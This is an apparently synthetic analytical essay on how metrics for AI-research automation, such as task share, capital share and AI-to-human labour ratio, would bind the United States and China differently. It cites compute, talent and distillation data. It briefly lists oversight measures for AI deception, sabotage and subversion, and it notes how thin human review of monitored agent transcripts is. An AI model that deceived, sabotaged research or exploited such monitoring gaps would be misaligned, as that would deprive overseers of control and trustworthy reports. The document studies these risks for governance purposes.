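# Unequal effects of AI research automation metrics on the United States and China

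## What is an automation threshold for AI research?

An automation threshold for AI research is a level of AI involvement in developing new AI systems at which a company or government has promised or threatened to act. A company might set one in its safety policy, two governments in a signed agreement, or one government in a warning to another. Each needs a way to measure AI involvement. American and Chinese laboratories differ in computing power, staff and how they organise the work, so the two countries would score differently on some measures. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which country reaches the threshold first.

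### The work and its automation

AI research covers the development and improvement of AI systems, including work on their safety and security. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides it into four activities. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. An idea might be a guess that some technique will raise performance, or a question about why a model behaves as it does. Second, they design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Third, they run the experiments. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run has to be spread over many machines, and the people watching it rely on rules of thumb and step in when something looks wrong. Fourth, they analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas.

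AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research work that people used to do. It ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of AI agents carrying out the entire research cycle. Automation also changes the tasks themselves. A researcher whose agents write all the code may spend the day reviewing it, which makes it harder to say how much of the job AI has taken over.

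Automating AI research differs from automating accountancy, for example, because better AI systems find improvements that lead to even better systems, which find further improvements. A laboratory can run many copies of an AI researcher at once, day and night, for as long as it has the compute (the computing power for training, testing and running AI systems). Nobody knows how strong this feedback loop will be. Chan and colleagues say that shortages of compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real workplaces could slow it, but they still find at least some acceleration plausible.

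Part of the problem for governments is that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the defences against them, and institutions that already need years to understand a new technology would have less time to do so. Fewer people might also understand or control what happens inside AI laboratories. The concern exists in both the United States and China. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

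### Deterrence by sabotage

A self-reinforcing lead is also a military problem, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a doctrine on it. The doctrine is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

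If one state tries to build AI far more capable than everyone else's and loses control of it, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals and perhaps even neutralise their nuclear deterrents. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and they have the means to do so, from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage relatively easy. A state that expects it has little to gain from trying and holds back. They think the AI powers are already in this position. They also note that the United States has considered preventive action against China before, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

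The threat is meant to deter "intelligence recursion", which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. Research with AI assistance does not count. But the shift from assistance to autonomy is gradual, and a rival has to judge from outside how far a laboratory has gone. If the threat applies too early, it punishes ordinary research done with good tools, but if it applies too late, the recursion may already have given its owner the advantage the threat was meant to prevent.

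Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, but defining escalation thresholds as a "wicked" one, open-ended and without a clean solution. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders, data centres far from population centres, and transparency about what those data centres do. A vague red line may still deter, but a government that draws one has to decide what evidence would count as crossing it.

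### Metric, threshold and response

A metric is a quantity meant to measure how far automation has gone, such as the task share, which is the fraction of research tasks, or of working time on them, that AI carries out. A threshold is a value of the metric, say 80%. The response is what happens when a country reaches the threshold, such as a notice to the other government, an inspection, a pause or an act of sabotage. One metric can have several thresholds, with a low one for a warning and a higher one for a limit. Two governments might agree to use the task share but disagree about the 80% threshold, or accept both and disagree about the response.

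Some companies already have thresholds, which Chan and colleagues collected in March 2026. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold applies when AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

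A threshold between governments can be an agreed limit or a unilateral red line. An agreed limit applies to both governments, and both must accept the metric, the number and a method of checking. A unilateral red line is one government's declaration of what it will not tolerate from the other. It does not require the other's consent, and the government that draws it uses its own intelligence to measure the metric. This difference affects which metrics are useful, because satellites can detect a new data centre, but nobody outside a laboratory can see how its researchers spend their hours unless the laboratory opens its records. MAIM relies on red lines, though transparency into data centres would require some cooperation. Some thresholds don't need a number, such as a rule that a human must approve certain steps.

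### Fourteen candidate metrics

Chan and colleagues wrote for companies, policymakers and researchers rather than treaty negotiators, but their 14 metrics are a convenient list of what one could measure. Ten relate to the extent of automation and four to oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. The ratings for ease and sensitivity also come from Chan and colleagues.

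| Metric | What it records | Sign of automation? | Ease of collection | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | AI scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Yes | High | Low |
| 2. AI against people | Gaps between AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | Yes | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. Oversight drills | Share of staged AI sabotage that monitoring catches | No | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
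| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency of AI to deceive or sabotage in tests | No | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed performance | Yes | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of AI use and benefit | Yes | High | Low |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching training runs | Yes | Low to moderate | High |
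| 8. Researchers' time | Share of time per activity, from tracking software | Yes | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defect reviews | Share of AI output with faults, by level of review | No | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | No | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Yes | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
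| 12. Compute distribution | Split of compute among training, experiments and other uses | Yes | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Capital share | Spending on compute as a percentage of all research spending | Yes | High | Moderate |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do, and with what human approval | Yes | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Metric 12 includes internal inference, in which a laboratory runs finished models for its own use, for instance as research agents. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute towards internal inference.

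The list omits some candidates. One is the labour ratio, which compares AI research labour, counted in the hours a skilled person would need to do the same work, with human research labour. Another is an estimate of the speed-up, or how much faster research advances with AI help than without it, which is close to what Anthropic's threshold describes. A third option is to look only at results, such as pretraining loss (or perplexity, the same measure on another scale), which measures how badly a base model, one that has had only its first round of training, predicts text it has not seen. Results can mislead because a laboratory that is behind may improve quickly through catch-up growth, by learning what the leader has already found, with less exploration and perhaps little automation.

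No single metric tracks automation perfectly, and Chan and colleagues advise considering several together. This approach suits a company's safety team better than a treaty, because each additional metric gives the parties to a treaty something else to dispute.

Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened, so once they look alarming, there may be little time left to act. Test scores are available earlier, but nobody can yet use them to reliably forecast what will happen in a working laboratory.

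AI could also do nearly all the tasks while one remaining human activity, such as setting the direction of research, limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose that activity used to take a tenth of the total time and that nothing can proceed without it. However fast AI does the rest, research can go at most ten times as fast as before. Automating the last tenth moves the task share from 90% to 100%, a smaller step than many before it, but it removes that limit (compute may well impose another). A threshold at 95% would not show how much the speed of research depends on automating the remaining tasks, and one at 100% would give no advance warning.

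Comparisons between companies are shaky too. Firms may define task categories differently or credit AI with a different share of a joint product. Productivity surveys are the hardest to compare because they rely on opinion. The companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest using standard protocols and independent third parties. Both are hard to arrange among competitors in one country, and would be considerably harder to arrange between the United States and China, where each government suspects the other's laboratories of working for the state.

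### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials have started to discuss AI risk, but there is no public record of them discussing metrics. Just before his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump said he expected no moves towards guardrails and wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit still produced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and a plan for a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue is called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while Hendrycks and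 colleagues use "superintelligence" only for AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

The incident channel is the closest thing the two countries have to a threshold, but its trigger is undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November meeting that the two countries would use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*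 (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to do "joint guardrails". They had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said both leaders accept that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and it attributes no remark about AI to Trump. None of these accounts makes clear whether the dialogue held its promised November round.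 The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither the AI passages that the two governments published in September nor these accounts of the Shenzhen meeting includes a numerical threshold for AI research automation. One reason for modest expectations, which the political scientist Sarah Kreps gave in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), is that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing. The US Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, as AsiaOne reported.

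### Unequal effects

If the talks ever turn to specific numbers, each side will ask which country a proposed definition would bind first. A neutral definition is one that both could accept without knowing the answer to that question. The obstacle is unequal effect, where the same metric and threshold bind one country earlier than the other, or burden it more, for reasons unrelated to danger. For example, two laboratories, one in each country, might each spend $60 million on compute and employ 200 researchers, who use AI in exactly the same way. If a researcher costs $200,000 in one country and $100,000 in the other, and there are no other costs, the capital share (compute as a share of total spending) is 60% in the first laboratory and 75% in the second. A threshold of 70% would then bind only the laboratory with the lower salaries.

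## How do the American and Chinese AI efforts differ?

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, pays researchers more and has the strongest models. China has many more companies trying to build frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time), and it now trains many of its own researchers from start to finish. These differences affect each metric differently. Salaries changed the capital share in the example above. A labour ratio also depends on how many people a laboratory employs, and internal inference depends on how many chips the laboratory can spare.

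### Computing power

Analysts often measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of a single H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where such chips end up. In *Geopolitics of AI*, it estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. That is a ratio of about seven to one. The analyst Dan Wang (2026) gives the same figure in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* In an older dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one.

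The ratio depends partly on whether one counts chips by location or by owner. A count by location misses the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. The Chinese figure leaves out rented foreign compute and smuggled chips.

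Smuggling substantially increases China's share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Google has roughly five million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million and China's 5% is about one million. Adding the median estimate for smuggling raises China's share to about 8%, and adding the highest raises it to 12% or 13%. If a treaty required each country to declare its chips, China would have to either admit to having the smuggled chips or leave them out.

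Even lawful Chinese data centres are hard to count. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data up to July 2025, advises treating the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But counting buildings would be no better, because a data centre can be anything from a small server hall to a site with a million AI chips.

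*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) provides the best public look at a single Chinese site, a campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of the campus and used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could shed, and therefore how much power its computers could draw. They excluded one zone with too little cooling for modern AI chips, which left four buildings. Three of these appeared to be running, based partly on coloured "ghosts" that moving cooling fans had left in an image. They then used Huawei's sales, with a four-month lag, to work out which chips were probably inside.

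They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the estimate for Colossus 2 is right. A government that set a red line for a site's capacity would face similar uncertainty if it relied on satellite images alone, and the images wouldn't show whether the chips were training models, running research agents or serving customers.

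Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data centre hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. The fourth building should raise Horinger's capacity to 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is about 14 to one, still twice the gap in national compute. A threshold for individual data centres would therefore bind the United States even earlier than one for national compute.

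The gap may also widen. Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), and Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China has plenty of energy for data centres, but American export controls limit the chips it can put in them. Because today's ratio depends on these controls, Washington could change it, for example by allowing more exports.

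### Researchers

Whether China is short of AI researchers depends on which researchers one counts and what one compares the number with, though people often assume that the United States has a natural lead in AI talent.

A national headcount is the broadest option, and its result depends largely on who is counted. It could include university lecturers, doctoral students and engineers who fit AI into cars, most of whom will never work on a frontier model. Each government could choose a definition that suited it.

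Conference papers give a narrower count. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, reprints a chart from *The Economist* that uses papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The United States and China lead the world on this count. The chart assigns researchers to the country where they work, so a graduate of a Beijing university who works in California counts as American. Using workplace rather than nationality is the right choice for measuring the staff available to each country's laboratories. The count would still miss people who work on unpublished research, which is a serious omission if frontier companies keep their best work secret.

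The best evidence on the staff of a single frontier laboratory concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised the industry in January 2025. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) traced the careers of everyone who met its criteria for authorship of DeepSeek's seven main technical papers. The first version of the study, summarised in a Hoover policy brief, covered 223 authors of five papers and recorded their publications, citations and affiliations. The update added two papers, the last from April 2026, and the pool grew to 356 despite a stricter criterion for inclusion.

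Of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 85 have unknown histories, so the true share could be anywhere from 41% to 65%. The 31 people who appear on all seven papers are more international, and only ten have China-only careers. The median author's citations rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's own papers.

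Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and that most of those with long stays in the United States had returned. But they started from a Chinese company's author lists, which are bound to include many people who came back, so they can't tell from this data how many Chinese researchers stayed in America. Dan Wang writes that many go to America for higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. The study does show that a Chinese laboratory can build strong models with staff who mostly never trained in the United States.

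An author list also differs from a staff list, because some of the 356 may have left and other employees may never have appeared on a paper. Judging whether DeepSeek is understaffed compared with OpenAI or Anthropic would require counting research staff at each company by the same definition.

For many metrics, the number of researchers matters less than the number per chip. If the United States has seven times as much compute as China, China has fewer researchers per chip only if it has less than a seventh as many researchers. That is unlikely, since China ranks alongside the United States at the top of the conference count. China may well have fewer elite researchers, but the United States probably has fewer relative to its compute.

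### Pay and chip prices

American laboratories pay researchers more, though the gap probably varies widely between new graduates and famous researchers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute than they would without American sanctions. Chinese companies also spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. If the price without sanctions is close to what Americans pay, American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies that year, which fits the estimates above.

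Data on individual sites is harder to use. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Both figures cover the whole site, so the second is not a chip price.

Lower salaries and more expensive chips both raise the capital share. In the earlier example, the American laboratory spent $60 million on compute and $40 million on 200 researchers, for a capital share of 60%. A Chinese laboratory with the same compute and staff, but a 60% higher price for compute and half the salaries, would spend $96 million on compute and $20 million on researchers, for a capital share of 83%. But Chinese laboratories have less compute. With a seventh as much, the same laboratory would spend about $14 million on compute, and its capital share would be only 41%. The threshold would therefore bind China first if only prices differed, but China's shortage of compute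 means it would bind the United States first.

### Laboratories and the lead

America's frontier work is concentrated in a few companies. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China. Chinese companies also have less money. The six leading ones earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan (2026) says that shortages of capital and chips hold back Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups.

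China therefore spreads a small amount of compute over many laboratories. AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5–10%, while DeepSeek has barely 1%. Epoch AI's more recent figure for Google is about 25%. If a threshold applied to the total AI labour in each laboratory, a Chinese company of DeepSeek's size would be well below it, even if dozens of such companies together did a great deal of automated research. An inspector would also have to keep up with a changing list of companies.

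This could change quickly, because a government can merge projects faster than it can build chip factories. If China pooled all of its roughly 10% of world compute, it would have a project about the size of OpenAI on these estimates, but smaller than Google. The real project would be smaller than that, because pooling everything would mean taking chips away from every other use. AI Futures Project argues that China could catch up or take the lead if it concentrated its compute better than the United States does, and Parrack considers the same possibility as an objection to slowing American development.

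Most estimates put the United States ahead of China. In April 2026 Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind, and in November Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months. But according to *Stanford report US losing ground to China in AI global usage growing* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that American and Chinese models often trade places at the top of benchmark rankings, sometimes with only a few percentage points between them. Both findings can be true if several months of progress add only a few points near the top of a test's scale. Rankings of finished models also give little information about how much AI helped to build them.

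Parrack thinks the lead in months matters less than the lead in compute. As AI improves, a country can use its chips to run more AI researchers and experiments at the same time, so a compute advantage increasingly becomes an advantage in labour too.

The table collects the main figures. Some rows give only a direction or cover only one country.

| Quantity | United States | China | Date and basis |
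|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location | 72% of the compute added since 2022 | About 10% | October 2026; customs and production data, Epoch AI |
| AI compute by owner | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% (all companies) | End of 2025; chip sales and company data, Epoch AI |
| Large AI site | Colossus 2: about 14 times Horinger | Horinger: 81,000 H100-equivalents | November 2026; satellite images and chip sales, Cottier and Bye |
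| Largest company's share of world compute | Google: about 15% or 25% | DeepSeek (not the largest): barely 1% | AI Futures Project; Epoch AI for the 25%, end of 2025 |
| Price of compute | Near the price without sanctions (assumed) | About 60% above the price without sanctions | Tentative estimate, AI Futures Project |
| Top conference authors | One of the two leading countries | One of the two leading countries | NeurIPS papers by place of work, MUFG |
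| Research authors at one laboratory | Outside the study | DeepSeek: 356 | June 2026; seven papers, Johnston and Zegart |
| Researchers' pay | Higher | Lower | November 2026; direction only, Dan Wang |
| Frontier laboratories | Three | Dozens, with changing membership | November 2026; Gul |
| Position | Six to nine months ahead | Follower | November 2026; Dan Wang |

### Catch-up growth and distillation

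Economists use the term "catch-up growth" for the growth of poor countries that adopt technologies rich ones have already developed. AI companies can also catch up by reading papers, studying openly released models and hiring people who know what worked elsewhere. This can spare them most of the leader's exploration. Suppose a leading laboratory tries 100 ideas at equal cost and five work. A rival that learns which five can skip the other 95. Even if it needs two attempts to reproduce each one, it makes the same progress with a tenth of the experiments. The gains shrink as followers approach the leader and have less left to copy.

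Distillation is a more direct method, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to give answers like the rest. This transfers some of the skill that the other company paid to develop, and it doesn't require access to that company's code or weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Many companies also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

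On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models, in breach of their developers' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the extraction from restricted models, its scale and the use of intermediaries to hide it.

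The agencies consider distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it considerably shortens development and lowers its cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But they also list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both models first appeared, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

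The Chinese commerce ministry replied the next day, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as "a neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of protecting a monopoly in computing power and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies, but said China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI. The foreign ministry dismissed the American advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry mostly defended distillation as normal practice rather than denying that it had happened.

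How much of China's progress comes from distillation is still disputed. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that analysts also credit Chinese laboratories with using scarce compute more efficiently. The two explanations are hard to separate from outside, because a laboratory that copies a good method may end up with a model as efficient as that of a laboratory that invents it.

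Distillation also makes it harder to say where AI labour takes place. The American agencies allege that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and analyse code for its own software development. If so, an American model did research work for a Chinese laboratory, probably on chips outside China. MiniMax's task share would include that work, but a count of internal inference on its own chips would exclude it, and Anthropic would record it as service to a customer.

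## Whom does a ratio of AI to human labour catch first?

If inspectors could determine which laboratory an AI agent was working for, they could calculate that laboratory's ratio of AI to human labour. A threshold on this ratio would first constrain the country that uses more AI labour per researcher. On today's figures, that is probably the United States, because it has much more compute.

### Two ways to write the ratio

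Let A be AI labour, measured as the number of skilled people needed to do the same work, and let H be the number of human researchers. The ratio can be A/H or A/(A+H), which is AI's share of all research labour. An A/H of 4 is a share of 80%, and an A/H of 9 is a share of 90%.

AI's share of the work is easier to read than the ratio A/H, but it barely changes once AI does nearly all the work. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If the 100 people still do the work of 100, AI's share is 99% in the first case and 99.9% in the second, while A/H rises from 99 to 999.

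Suppose two countries each have AI labour equivalent to 9,000 human researchers. If the first also has 3,000 human researchers and the second has 1,000, AI makes up 75% of research labour in the first and 90% in the second. A threshold of 80% would catch only the second country, although its total research labour is smaller (10,000 against 12,000).

An 80% threshold in effect allows each country AI labour worth four times its human staff. The first country, with 3,000 researchers, can go on to AI labour worth 12,000, while the second, with 1,000, would have had to stop at 4,000. This difference might be reasonable if more people per agent meant better oversight, but that depends on what the people do. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000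 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Another 2,000 researchers would improve oversight only if some of them read transcripts.

### Compute per researcher

In reality the two countries don't have the same AI labour. It comes from running models on chips, so A = C × w, where C is the compute given to research agents and w is the work done per unit of compute. Dividing by H gives:

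A/H = (C/H) × w

If w is the same everywhere, the ratio depends only on compute per researcher, and a country with more researchers can still cross the threshold first if its lead in chips is larger than its lead in researchers. Suppose the second country's AI labour is worth only 3,000 researchers and the first country's is worth seven times as much, or 21,000. With 1,000 human researchers, the second country has an AI share of 75%. The first country has 3,000 human researchers and an AI share of 87.5%, so the threshold now catches it first, even though it has three times the staff.

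If the United States and China give the same fraction of their compute to research agents and get the same work from each unit of compute, China would cross first only if the American lead in researchers were large enough. The table shows how large that lead would have to be under several ways of counting chips.

| Compute compared | Times as many researchers the United States would need for China to cross first |
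|---|---|
| All AI compute, by location | More than 7 |
| AI compute by owner (five American companies, all Chinese ones) | More than 14 |
| By owner, with the median estimate of smuggled chips | More than 8 |
| By owner, with the highest estimate of smuggled chips | More than 5 |
| OpenAI and DeepSeek | More than 5 to 10 |

No known national headcounts of researchers differ by anything close to these multiples. Even if the United States had three times as many researchers as China, its ratio of AI to human labour would still be more than twice China's when counting by location. Better American models would raise w and widen the gap, though Chinese laboratories may close some of it by using their chips more efficiently.

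The number of researchers would decide which country the ratio catches first only if the two countries had similar amounts of AI labour. China could roughly match the American amount by giving agents a much larger fraction of its chips, say 35% against an American 5%, or by renting agents and chips abroad.

The comparison between individual laboratories is less certain. If DeepSeek's 356 paper authors roughly represent its research staff, OpenAI would need between 1,800 and 3,600 researchers to have as little compute per person as DeepSeek. It might have that many if "researcher" is defined broadly enough.

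### Converting AI work into human hours

At least one laboratory publishes something like a labour ratio. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Agents' share of total workdays was therefore 76% in mid-August and 85% in November, so by this measure OpenAI crossed an 80% threshold in the autumn of 2026. No comparable figure seems to be public for a Chinese laboratory.

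But OpenAI counts the time that agents run, which is not AI labour in the sense of A. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once. An agent can produce more in an hour than a person, because models write code much faster, or it can fail and produce nothing of value.

Using OpenAI's figures, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without help finish 46% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful cases.

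At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher-workday, OpenAI is above the 80% threshold only if an agent-hour is worth at least 0.7 researcher-hours. AI's share of labour is 74% if an agent-hour is worth half a researcher-hour, and 92% if it is worth two. A treaty's negotiators would therefore argue about this exchange rate as much as about the threshold.

Anthropic's figures show how much the measured amount of AI labour depends on the counting rules. Pistillo and colleagues note that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Running around the clock, they would supply 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day. But Anthropic says that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that holds for these agents, excluding the waiting time reduces the total to 18,000.

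Counting finished work would be better. Testers could time skilled people on a set of research tasks and credit an agent with the human time for each task it completes, minus the time people spend helping it. An agent that finished a three-hour task with half an hour of help would get credit for two and a half hours. Weaker models would then get less credit for the same running time.

This would still leave room for dispute over which tasks to test. The choice matters a great deal because OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The testers would also have to repeat the work for every important new model, including unreleased ones, which Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to let each other test.

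Even finished work can be worth less than the hours a person would have needed to do it. When code costs almost nothing, researchers have agents write code that nobody would have paid a colleague to write. Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation organisation METR, similarly argues that a jump in code output overstates the gain in research labour, though some of his colleagues disagree. Counting hours also treats watching a training run the same as deciding what to train. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August, and people still set the research priorities.

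Some analysts compare costs instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", a dollar measure of how cost-effectively agents solve problems, and OpenAI's November follow-up compares agent use with labour costs. If a treaty used dollars, its ratio would also depend on differences in pay and model prices.

The median OpenAI researcher, for example, uses agents worth more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay. At a salary of $200,000, or about $800 per working day, the ratio is 0.75. If a Chinese researcher earned half as much and used the same number of tokens from a model that sold for a tenth of the price, the ratio would be 0.15. The American laboratory would seem five times as automated, even though both researchers used the same number of tokens.

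### Headcount

The number of researchers is itself the eleventh metric on the list from Chan and colleagues. They would record how many AI researchers a company has in each team, how senior they are and how widely their performance varies, using salaries or compute budgets as a rough guide. They leave out business staff and anyone who builds products on top of existing models. OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A broader definition like this raises H and lowers the ratio.

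Headcount may fall when a few people with AI can do the work of many. A widening gap between the best and worst performers could be another sign of automation, if AI tools help some researchers much more than others. Companies already keep records of both, and outsiders can estimate some of this data from LinkedIn, at least in countries where researchers use it.

Automation can make people more valuable until the last step is automated. If each researcher can direct ten agents, hiring one more person also adds the work of ten agents, so a laboratory with enough chips has good reason to keep hiring. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that headcount could stay high or even rise as long as something essential depends on people.

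Fourie reaches a similar conclusion in *AI and the Research Team*, using an economic model. AI makes research cheaper, so laboratories expand, but it also takes over tasks, so each unit of research needs fewer people. Team size can rise and then fall, with at most one peak. If AI could eventually do all of a team's tasks, the peak typically comes when automation is nearly complete. If the model is right, a government waiting for headcount to fall would be warned very late.

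Headcount also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as funding, the job market or a new strategy. A Chinese start-up that ran out of money and dismissed a third of its staff would appear to be growing more automated, while an American laboratory that had just raised billions and was hiring would appear to be growing less so.

### Lowering the ratio by hiring

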